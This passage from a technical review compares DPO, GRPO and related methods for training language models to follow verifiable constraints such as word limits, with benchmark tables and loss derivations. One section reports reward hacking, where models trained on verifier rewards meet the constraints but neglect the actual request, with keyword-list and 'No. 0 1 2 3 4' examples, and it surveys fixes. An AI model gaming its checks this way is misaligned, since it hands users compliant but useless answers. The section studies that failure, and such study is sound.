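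A starting score of 32% is hard to believe for this model, since the older and slightly smaller Mistral model scored 52.7% in the July comparison. The starting chat score is also low. Yang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 13.5% on AlpacaEval 2, whereas *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study by researchers at Meta and New York University, reports 22.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another 39 prompts pass under loose scoring, so many answers failed only because of a first line, a last line or some asterisks. A wrong prompt template or stray text around the answers could produce this pattern, but the appendix doesn't describe the template or the sampling settings, so the cause is unknown. The same fault presumably affects the scores before and after DPO, so they still suggest that DPO made no dramatic difference. However, the difference of nine prompts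 is less than one standard error, so the run can't show whether DPO had a smaller effect.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team applied SFT on the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on the pairs. Prompt-level strict accuracy rose from 10.7% to 16.5% after SFT and to 18.7% after DPO. DPO's gain over SFT is 12 prompts, or about 1.4 standard errors of a single score, and the team ran each configuration only once.

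| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Prompts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (Yao and colleagues) | 52.7 | 54.9 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Yao and colleagues) | 58.5 | 59.2 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Yang and colleagues) | 32.4 | 34.0 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Cho and colleagues) | 16.5 | 18.7 | 12 |

None of these four gains would be convincing alone, but all are positive, so a small real benefit of a point or two is more likely than none. The benefit may be slightly larger than the table suggests, because each paper introduces a rival to DPO, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the DPO baseline.

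### Repairs to the loss

Two of the rivals address weaknesses in the DPO loss that could matter for adherence. Cho and colleagues address the problem that the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose that the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training moves these to 0.2 and 0.001, the margin is

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.1} = -0.69 + 4.61 = 3.91$$

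The combined probability of the two answers has fallen from 50% to 20%. The other 30 percentage points have moved to answers that nobody compared, which may or may not satisfy the prompt's constraints.

BDPO replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with the average of that probability and the reference model's. In the example this average is 0.0505, so the margin becomes −0.69 + 0.68, or about −0.01. Lowering the rejected answer's probability further can no longer make up for a drop in the chosen answer's. With the small Qwen model, BDPO reached 21.3% on IFEval, 14 prompts more than DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BDPO scored 69.5% and DPO 66.9%, again a difference of 14 prompts, though the paper gives no score for that model before preference training.

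Yang and colleagues look at pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way round. For one pair, let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The exact solution of the RLHF objective has

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −20 and the reward term is 0.2, the rejected answer is still far more likely under the ideal model. DPO would keep raising $\delta$ on such a pair, but with a shrinking gradient. Moving $\delta$ from −20 to −15 gives a margin of 5, which at $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47 without changing which answer is more likely. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of their pairs are of this kind. Some of these pairs probably reflect length more than quality, because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability.

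The proposed remedy, CPO, requires a larger margin on pairs whose answers have low probability under the reference model. The model trained with CPO passed 190 prompts under strict scoring, compared with 184 for DPO and 183 for SimPO.

Neither repair changes the information in the labels. The methods also don't rank in a stable order on IFEval. DPO scored highest of the standard methods in the July comparison but lowest of eight preference methods on the small Qwen model. SPPO, which improves the model over several rounds using comparisons between its own answers, came second of the eight on Qwen but below DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO on Mistral.

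### Judge scores and exact adherence

Before these methods appeared, comparisons of preference datasets often used measures that mix adherence and chat quality. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B, an earlier Ai2 model, with 14 versions of public preference data. Their main comparison averages IFEval and two editions of AlpacaEval into one instruction-following score.

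| Preference data | Who or what decided the label | Instruction-following average |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 44.2 |
| PRM800k | People checking steps in maths solutions | 43.4 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 45.4 |
| Nectar | An LLM judge | 47.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users of a chatbot comparison site | 50.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 51.1 |
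| UltraFeedback, mean of separate ratings | GPT-4 | 52.8 |

The gain of 8.6 points in the last row could come mostly from AlpacaEval, which an LLM judge scores, so it isn't evidence of better adherence. The averages show that the choice of data matters a great deal. In a further test on parts of UltraFeedback, the choice of prompts mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers, which made little difference.

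In the same paper, optimising harder for the preferences in five datasets apparently made answers more attractive to a judge but less compliant with instructions. Ivison and colleagues trained on these datasets with PPO as well as DPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and it uses a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs to score answers that the model samples during training. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval too. Yet its combined average, which also includes IFEval, was only 0.1 points higher. If the three benchmarks have equal weight, PPO's IFEval scores must have been lower than DPO's by about three points or more.

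One possible reason is that judges' ratings depend mostly on style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a correlation of 0.999 between the style ratings and overall ratings given by four LLM judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove that style caused the overall rating, since good models may do well on both. But in another experiment the researchers put one kind of fault into all of a model's answers, and the judges penalised some kinds much more than others. A judge can therefore detect a fault and still give it little weight, as GPT-4o may have done with broken constraints in the Tülu 3 data.

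The later runs also fit the view that chat quality and exact instruction adherence are only loosely connected, which makes a judge's score a poor substitute for a verifier's. When Yang and colleagues applied DPO, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.5% to 25.1%, while IFEval changed by nine prompts. In Yao and colleagues' runs with Mistral, DPO raised IFEval slightly but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten by GPT-4o, from 7.41 to 7.08.

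### Why length limits are at risk

General preference training is more likely to damage adherence to length limits than to any other constraint, because people and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Longer answers cover more and usually look more thorough. They also have more room for mistakes, but raters can miss these. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives a typical example from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In 3,200 pairs of a top-ranked and a lower-ranked answer, the top-ranked one was longer by at least ten words in 1,894 and shorter by at least ten words in 1,083.

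DPO on such pairs therefore favours length as well as quality. Few prompts in public preference data specify a length, so hardly any pairs teach the model to match length to the request. In the July comparison, the Mistral model's answers grew by about 10% after DPO and by 15% after SimPO.

Making answers even 10% longer can cause many more of them to exceed a word limit. Suppose a model is asked for at most 200 words, and its answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 185 words and a standard deviation of 15. About 16% of its answers exceed the limit. If training makes every answer 10% longer, the mean rises to 203.5 words and about 58% exceed it. If the instruction were "at least 200 words", the same change would raise compliance from about 16% to 58%, so the two effects can cancel out in an IFEval total.

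Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers, however. After DPO on ArmoRM-labelled pairs, Yang and colleagues' model gave 4% shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2. Whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the pairs and on how long the model's answers were before training.

### Pairs with a length limit in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tests this constraint directly by starting each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts with an instruction such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less." Each limit was the length of the shortest answer to that prompt from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. A good answer within the limit therefore existed for every prompt, but one version of GPT-4 Turbo still exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

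They then built training pairs in which the length limit could determine which answer was labelled as chosen. For example, if annotators preferred a rich 120-word description of Lisbon to a plain 40-word one, the method, called LIFT, makes two new pairs from them. In one, the prompt allows 130 words, so both answers comply and the rich one remains the chosen answer. In the other, the prompt sets a random limit between 40 and 120 words, say 70. The rich answer is now too long, so the plain one becomes the chosen answer.

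The same two texts thus appear with opposite labels. A general preference for long or short answers can't fit both pairs, which differ only in the number in the prompt. If annotators originally preferred the shorter answer, the new pairs keep the original labels under both limits.

The researchers took the 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, dropped those with a length difference under ten words, and made 5,954 new ones. By their own rule, the labels should switch in 1,894 of the new pairs, but the paper's text gives 1,083. They trained one set of models on the original pairs and another on both the original and new pairs. The table shows the percentage of answers that broke the limit.

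| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with length-instructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 62.6 | 65.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 71.6 | 58.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0 | 7.1 | 3.1 |

Ordinary DPO had no consistent effect. It halved the violations of Llama 2 70B Chat, whose answers to these prompts shrank from an average of 162 words to 135. That model was already wordy, and the OpenAssistant answers probably taught it to write shorter ones, even though annotators had mostly preferred the longer of two answers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, neither the average length nor the violation rate changed much. The training also included SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so the differences between the first two columns of figures don't isolate the effect of DPO.

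The comparison between the two kinds of DPO is much better controlled, because both used the same original pairs and training procedure. Adding the length-instructed pairs cut violations by 4 to 59 percentage points. With 802 prompts, even the smallest difference is more than three standard errors.

Shorter answers can't account for all of the improvement. Llama 3 8B Instruct broke fewer limits after training with the length-instructed pairs than after ordinary DPO, even though its answers were longer on average (161 words against 143). The researchers also tried R-DPO, a variant that penalises length in the loss. Its stronger setting cut the average for Llama 2 70B Base from 216 words to 178, but 45% of the answers were still too long. When the researchers tightened every limit in steps, down to a tenth of its original value, the violation rates for ordinary DPO and R-DPO rose towards 100%.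 With the length-instructed pairs, the rate stayed below 10%, even though most limits in training were between 50 and 300 words and nearly all the limits at the tightest step were under 50.

Chat quality suffered little. On ordinary AlpacaEval 2 prompts with no length limit, the models trained on length-instructed pairs had win rates between 3.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher than those trained with ordinary DPO. Llama 2 70B Base wrote slightly longer answers than after ordinary DPO, 220 words compared with 211, so it had not simply learned to be brief.

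The training and test prompts used the same sentence to state the limit, so the result may look better than it would in normal use. The paper doesn't test other wordings, such as "keep it under 100 words", or limits placed at the end of a long request. It also doesn't test minimum lengths, so a model could do very well on this test and still miss other kinds of length instruction.

*LIFEBench* (2025) tested more recent models on exact lengths and upper limits, and most did badly on exact lengths. Almost all scored over 90 out of 100 with upper limits above 2,048 words, presumably because few answers run that long. Short upper limits were still difficult, particularly for models that developers had optimised for writing long texts. This would be expected if training models to write at length weakens their control over length. But the benchmark compares finished models, so it can't separate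 the effect of DPO from that of the other training stages.

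## The same verified constraints trained by DPO and by reinforcement learning

Programs can check many constraints besides length. A developer can use these verifiers to label pairs for DPO or to reward the model's own answers in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025, keeping the prompts, verifiers and starting models the same.

### One set of prompts, two training methods

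The team took instructions from Tülu 3's SFT data and attached up to five constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, 29 further types the team wrote for training. IFTrain's constraints include copying part of the prompt, avoiding full stops and using no word twice. Five models then answered the prompts: Tülu 3 70B, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B Chat.

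In each preference pair, the chosen answer passed every verifier and the rejected answer failed at least one. No judge rated helpfulness. A prompt could supply a pair only if it had both kinds of answer, and 31,751 prompts had both.

The team ran DPO on these pairs and GRPO on the same prompts. Both started from two Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, one taken after SFT and the other after Tülu 3's own DPO stage. GRPO needs no pairs. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of answers (16 in the team's usual setup), and the verifiers give each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

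$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 answers pass and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has one of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward is the sum of the results, so an answer that meets four of five can get a higher reward than one that meets two.

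| Starting checkpoint | Benchmark | Before | After DPO on verified pairs | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

On IFEval, GRPO passed 48 more prompts than DPO when training started from the SFT checkpoint and 54 more when it started from the DPO checkpoint. These gaps are 3.8 and 4.6 standard errors even if we treat the scores as independent, so noise can't explain them.

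DPO still improved the SFT model by 4.1 points, or 22 prompts, which is slightly above the rough threshold for a paired comparison. Tülu 3's DPO stage gained twice as much from the same checkpoint, but it used more than eight times as many pairs, so the two results don't show whether a verifier or a judge provides better labels.

The further DPO round lowered the IFEval score by 1.4 points, or eight prompts, which is within noise at less than one standard error. The score may not have fallen at all, because the figure from before training uses loose scoring and the paper doesn't make clear whether the later one is loose or strict. The results are labelled "strict", but that is also the team's name for the set of pairs. IFBench rose by about four points in the same round, or roughly 1.5 standard errors. At most, these two figures support the conclusion that the extra round did little for familiar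 constraints and may have helped with others.

A rise on IFBench without one on IFEval would make some sense, since the training data included IFTrain, and some of IFTrain's constraints closely resemble IFBench's. For example, both include a constraint requiring a given keyword at a specified word position in a specified sentence. IFBench is therefore a less independent test for models trained on IFTrain than it was for the original Tülu 3 models.

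Pyatkin and colleagues write that GRPO consistently outperforms DPO on both benchmarks. GRPO scores higher in every case, but the IFBench gaps are only 3.4 and 1.3 points, and with standard errors of about 2.6 points, neither is distinguishable from zero. In this experiment, GRPO has a clear advantage only on IFEval's own types of constraint.

The results also suggest that running general DPO before reinforcement learning helps. GRPO finished 3.9 points higher on IFEval when it started from the DPO checkpoint.

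### Why the verified pairs may have taught less

Pyatkin and colleagues emphasise that the preference pairs are hard to make. Most models passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones. Qwen 72B did best but met every constraint on only 26% of prompts, while Llama 3 8B did so on 6%. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and only 2% were for prompts with five. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to find a correct answer in advance, because the verifiers can score whatever the model writes.

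This explains why a DPO dataset ends up with mostly easy prompts, but it can't explain the gap in the table, because GRPO trained on the same 31,751 prompts. It is more relevant to the team's strongest run, in which GRPO started from the same DPO checkpoint but could also use prompts that had no valid pair. That run scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, the latter 14 points higher than the controlled GRPO run. The runs may also have differed in amount of data and length of training, so the harder prompts may not account for the whole gain.

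The paper doesn't test why GRPO did better on identical prompts, but one plausible reason is that the pairs were off-policy. Suppose the 8B model usually fails the Lisbon prompt by adding a stray comma, while the rejected answer in the pair, written by Yi 34B, fails by having four bullets. DPO makes the four-bullet answer less likely, although the model would rarely have written it, and does nothing specific about the comma. Under GRPO, the comma appears in the model's own answers and lowers their reward.

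Using several models adds another problem. The larger ones passed more often, so they probably wrote a disproportionate share of the chosen answers, and DPO may have taught the 8B model some of their style along with their compliance.

A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as training goes on. Once the model has a large margin on a pair, that pair has little effect. If the model starts making a different mistake, such as adding a summary after the third bullet, the set may not contain an example of it. GRPO keeps sampling new answers, so the verifiers can score new mistakes as they arise.

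The labels also discard information about partial success. An answer that met four of five constraints could be rejected just like one that met none, whereas GRPO's reward distinguishes the two. None of these explanations is specific to the DPO loss, and a developer could address them all by changing how the pairs are made.

### Answers that satisfy the verifier and neglect the task

Reinforcement learning on constraints raised pass rates in most of the categories where the model had done worst. Compared with the DPO checkpoint, the strongest run increased the pass rate on IFBench's word constraints from 7.0% to 48.1% and on its sentence constraints from 13.3% to 36.7%. On IFEval's length constraints, the rate rose from 68.6% to 89.3%.

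However, the same run lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores for general ability fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The flower-shop answer made of repeated keywords came from this kind of training. The reward checked only the constraints, so the model could neglect the question without lowering its reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

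*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) later found the same problem in other models. The team repeated the training on the 95,373 constraint prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. They used five setups: Tülu 3 8B after DPO, and two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a thinking trace. On average, the models met every constraint on 44.9% of IFBench prompts after training, up from 27.0% before. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer served the request on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in all five setups.

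Finished models can behave the same way. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that called for an explanation, three LLM judges rated its answer 9.33 on average. When they added an instruction to include exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This answer passed the verifier, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Some constraints unavoidably reduce quality, such as requiring a recipe never to repeat a word. The loss in this example was clearly avoidable, because an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

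It is not known whether DPO on verified pairs does similar damage. Pyatkin and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores for their main GRPO models but not for the models they trained with DPO on the 31,751 pairs. Both answers in each pair came from ordinary chat models, which probably attempted the task, so DPO had less chance to reinforce answers that meet the constraints without doing the task. This is a reason to expect less damage from DPO.

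### Adding quality to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by adding a general reward model, which Ai2 had trained on preference data for Tülu 3. If $V$ is the reward from the verifiers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

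The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. For a prompt with one constraint worth one point, a good answer that complies gets a reward of 2, a poor answer that complies gets 0.5, and an answer that breaks the constraint gets 0, however good it is. Training therefore still rewards compliance when the answer is poor, but the reward is four times as large when the answer is also good.

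| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | GRPO, verifiers only | GRPO, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided most of the loss in chat quality, but it also reduced the IFEval gain by more than half and the IFBench gain by about three quarters. Training with it lasted 1,100 steps, while the team's runs typically took around 2,000, so longer training might have recovered some of the difference. The remaining IFEval gain of 5.0 points is larger than the noise.

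*IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that this kind of mixture trades instruction following against general ability without removing the cause of the problem. It proposes a separate check of whether an answer fulfils the intent of the request, and "trip wires" that detect reward hacking.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, object more specifically that a general reward model rates overall quality without separating the task from the constraints. (Their LIFT is unrelated to the length-limit method of the same name.) They ask models to write documents with a given outline and attach constraints to individual sections. An LLM judge checks the constraints that specify what a section must discuss, so an answer that satisfies only the formatting rules earns almost no reward. However, the reward again depends on a judge, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (an F1 score of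 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Yoon and colleagues avoid using a judge in training. Their method, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The verifiers serve as a proxy for the first factor, whether the answer meets the constraints. An ordinary verifier reward does not measure the second factor, which is how plausible the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. For example, a list of bold keywords would be a very unlikely response to a question about a flower shop's profits.

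Simply rewarding answers that are likely under the starting model failed, because the model being trained learned to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. CALIF instead sets a likelihood range for each prompt. The starting model answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the per-token likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, are the bounds. A new answer whose likelihood falls within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it earns any verifier reward. An answer below the range keeps its ordinary reward, and an answer above it gets no reward.

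Averaged over the same five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting value. Its gain on IFBench was also less than half the gain from training with verifiers alone. On three other benchmarks, which use rubrics to test a wider range of instructions, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with verifiers alone did so in only 14. Some of the extra IFBench gain from training with verifiers alone therefore didn't help with instructions in general.

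### DPO with fresh answers and partial success

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a form of DPO did better than GRPO. Unlike the 2025 pairs, these come from the model being trained, which writes 16 new answers per prompt throughout the run, and their chosen answers don't have to meet every constraint.

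DPO-Pareto forms a pair whenever one answer passes every check that the other passes and at least one more, which is the definition of Pareto dominance.

| Answer | Exactly three bullets | No commas |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

A dominates the other three, and B and C each dominate D, which makes five pairs. B and C don't form a pair because each passes a check that the other fails. If the model had not written A, the rule used in 2025 would have found no pairs, while DPO-Pareto would still learn from B against D and C against D. DPO-Pareto averages the ordinary DPO loss over all the pairs for a prompt.

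The paper's method, POLPO, uses the same comparisons but treats them jointly. It gives each answer a score $s_i = \beta\rho(y_i)$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the DPO loss. The Plackett-Luce model, a standard ranking model, turns these scores into ranking probabilities by filling the places in order. The probability that answer $i$ takes the next place is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all answers $j$ not yet placed. POLPO maximises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. In the example, A must come first and D last, but B and C can take either order. Two of the 24 rankings fit, so their combined probability is 1/12 at the start of training, when all scores are equal. With only one comparison, POLPO is identical to DPO.

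Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the constraint prompts released in 2025 and held out 1,983 for testing. They compared these methods with two forms of GRPO and with GDPO, another reinforcement learning method. GRPO-All rewards only answers that meet every constraint, while GRPO-Rate rewards the fraction met. GDPO normalises the result for each constraint separately before combining them. GraphDPO, another relative of DPO, compares each answer at once with all the answers it dominates. The table gives the percentage of test prompts with every constraint met, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

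| Constraints in the prompt | Before training | GRPO-All | GRPO-Rate | GDPO | GraphDPO | DPO-Pareto | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
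| All prompts | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 61.3 |

DPO-Pareto scored highest on prompts with one or four constraints, and POLPO scored highest on the others. The differences are too small to matter. DPO-Pareto led by about one prompt on those with one constraint and about three on those with four, and POLPO led overall by about six prompts.

DPO-Pareto beat both forms of GRPO at every number of constraints and scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO-Rate overall. The gap is about 77 prompts, or 3.5 standard errors of a single score. Variation between seeds was also too small to explain the gap, with standard deviations of 0.6 points for DPO-Pareto and 1.7 for GRPO-Rate.

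This makes it unlikely that the DPO loss held DPO back in the 2025 experiment. The fixed, off-policy pairs are a better explanation, although the two experiments also used different models and settings. Running DPO-Pareto on a fixed set of answers would show how much the fresh sampling contributes.

Learning from partial success probably helped too. Before training, 47.7% of the prompts that Yamashita and colleagues sampled produced at least one Pareto pair, while only 17.7% produced both a fully compliant answer and a non-compliant one. But GRPO-Rate also learns from partial success and could use the same 47.7% of prompts, so this can't explain DPO-Pareto's lead over it. The ban on comparing answers like B and C isn't an obvious explanation either, because fewer than one in ten prompts initially produced such a conflict alongside a usable pair. The remaining explanations are differences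 in how the losses weight the answers, or in how well the training settings suited each method. Yamashita and colleagues list a single learning rate for their constraint experiments, but they chose one for each method in most of their coding experiments.

DPO-Pareto did not beat GRPO everywhere. On MulDimIF, a separate collection of constraint prompts with its own training data, it scored 89.0%, against 89.1% for GRPO-Rate and 90.1% for POLPO. On programming problems, where the checks are tests of the code, it did no better than GRPO and usually slightly worse. The constraint results come from held-out prompts with the same constraint types as the training data, so they don't measure performance on unfamiliar types.

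It also loses much of the convenience that made DPO popular, because a developer has to generate and check new answers throughout training, as in reinforcement learning, and can't just reuse a stored dataset. Relying on verifiers also creates the same opportunity for reward hacking. Yamashita and colleagues did not measure answer quality in their main constraint experiment, so some of the compliant answers may have had no useful content.

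For maths problems with added constraints, the study included the correctness of the answer as one of the checks, so a response that followed the format but gave the wrong answer could no longer dominate a correct one. The study trained Qwen3-0.6B with its thinking trace enabled and tested it on the 420 problems in the MathIF benchmark.

| Method | All constraints met | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
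| Before training | 25.2 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| GRPO-All | 41.9 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| GRPO-Rate | 70.5 | 38.8 | 30.7 |
| GDPO | 58.6 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| GraphDPO | 56.4 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO-Pareto | 72.6 | 40.2 | 31.9 |
| POLPO | 78.1 | 40.2 | 33.8 |

Adherence and correctness rose together under every method. Some of the improvement may come from responses finishing the thinking trace more often, because a response that never closed it failed every check. DPO-Pareto beat GRPO-Rate by only five problems on the combined measure, so the two are effectively level here too. Checking correctness this way requires a known answer, so it works for maths problems but not for tasks such as describing Lisbon.

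## Format training with and without supervised fine-tuning first

The DPO runs on verified constraints so far started from models that had already been through general SFT. In *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding another round of SFT just before DPO helps, training on correct answers to the constrained prompts. DPO alone raised scores by a few points and then lost part of the gain, while SFT followed by DPO raised them by 22 to 27 points.

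### A dataset with three levels of difficulty

The team built a dataset called VFF ("verifiable format following") from about 60 constraint templates. People wrote the first 16, and GPT-4 helped extend the list. Each template has an instruction (usually with a blank), a list of values for the blank, and a short Python function as the verifier. One template limits the response to 30, 50 or 100 words, and its function counts the words. Another requires the entire output to be JSON, and its function tries to parse it.

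Wang and colleagues attached randomly chosen constraints to questions from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. Level 1 prompts have one constraint, level 2 two and level 3 three. An answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, as in IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. Each level has about 10,000 training prompts and 7,000 test prompts.

Some of the combinations are odd. One level 3 prompt asks for five job interview questions in exactly six paragraphs and 50 to 110 words, with every sentence starting with A. One failed answer began almost every sentence with "Amazingly".

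The model in training wrote the answers, and the verifiers classified them as passing or failing. Passing answers became SFT examples, and a passing and a failing answer to the same prompt formed a preference pair. To get more passing answers, the team showed the model a failed answer as an example. At level 1, this produced a passing answer for 7,775 of 9,865 prompts, compared with 5,440 without the example. However, this method produced only 1,040 preference pairs, presumably because most prompts had only passing or only failing answers.

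Training had three stages. Stage 1 used SFT on passing answers to level 1 prompts, then DPO on the pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1. The trained model then generated new answers for stage 2, which used level 2 prompts, and again for stage 3.

### What SFT and DPO each contributed

The team compared this procedure with SFT alone and DPO alone, using Llama 3 8B. They tested every checkpoint at all three levels.

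| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.75 | 32.19 | 16.66 |
| Stage 1, SFT only | 61.22 | 30.94 | 15.20 |
| Stage 1, DPO only | 63.26 | 37.14 | 20.29 |
| Stage 1, SFT then DPO | 77.96 | 50.68 | 30.00 |
| Stage 2, SFT only | 76.58 | 50.87 | 29.43 |
| Stage 2, DPO only | 62.71 | 34.81 | 18.80 |
| Stage 2, SFT then DPO | 82.79 | 56.94 | 35.44 |
| Stage 3, SFT only | 79.86 | 53.56 | 32.26 |
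| Stage 3, DPO only | 62.25 | 34.73 | 17.95 |
| Stage 3, SFT then DPO | 85.56 | 59.67 | 38.36 |

Training with DPO alone raised scores by between 3.5 and 5.0 points in stage 1. Scores then fell by 1.0 points at level 1, 2.4 at level 2 and 2.3 at level 3, but the model still finished above its starting score at every level. Wang and colleagues write that DPO alone harms performance as training proceeds, which is true only relative to stage 1.

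With 7,000 test prompts, the standard error of a score is about half a point. The losses at levels 2 and 3 are at least three standard errors even if the scores are independent, but the loss at level 1 could be noise. The team measured the untrained model twice, and its level 1 scores differed by 0.6 points, more than the loss from DPO alone at that level in either later stage. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

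Combining SFT and DPO had a much larger effect than the separate results would suggest. In stage 1, SFT alone changed the scores by no more than 1.5 points in either direction, and DPO alone did somewhat better. Together they added 18 points at levels 1 and 2 and 13 at level 3.

The later SFT-only scores are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which checkpoint those runs started from. They probably started from the model that had completed SFT and DPO in the previous stage, as in the main procedure. In that case, SFT lowered the level 1 score by 1.4 points in stage 2 and by 2.9 in stage 3, and DPO then raised it by about six points each time, so DPO would account for the whole net gain in both stages. The table would also contain no test of three stages of SFT without DPO. If the SFT-only runs never included DPO, SFT barely changed the level 1 score in stage 1 and then raised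 it by 15 points in stage 2, which would be strange. Either way, the model scored about six points higher at every level after the full procedure than after SFT only in stage 3.

The improvement mostly didn't carry over to IFEval, even though VFF also has constraints on length, language and JSON. Llama 3 8B's prompt-level strict accuracy went from 68.2 to 68.5 after all three stages. (Yang and colleagues started from about 32% with the same model family and size, which makes a fault in their evaluation look even more likely.) Mistral 7B fell from 40.9 to 37.5, which could be noise. Llama 2 7B rose from 31.4 to 40.5, but its starting model may not have been working properly, since it scored 13.0 before training and 69.6 afterwards on InfoBench, where GPT-4 judges general instruction following.

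Llama 3 8B's InfoBench score also fell from 83.1 to 78.1. On a sample of VFF and IFEval prompts, human raters and GPT-4o preferred the model's answers after training, but their ratings took into account whether the answers met the constraints, so they don't show whether the content improved.

### How a chosen answer becomes less likely

One possible reason for the decline under DPO alone is the problem that Cho and colleagues designed BDPO to address, that the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose that the starting model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −52. After training, these are −60 and −90. With $\beta$ at 0.1,

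$$\beta m = 0.1\,\big[(-60+50) - (-90+52)\big] = 0.1\,(-10+38) = 2.8$$

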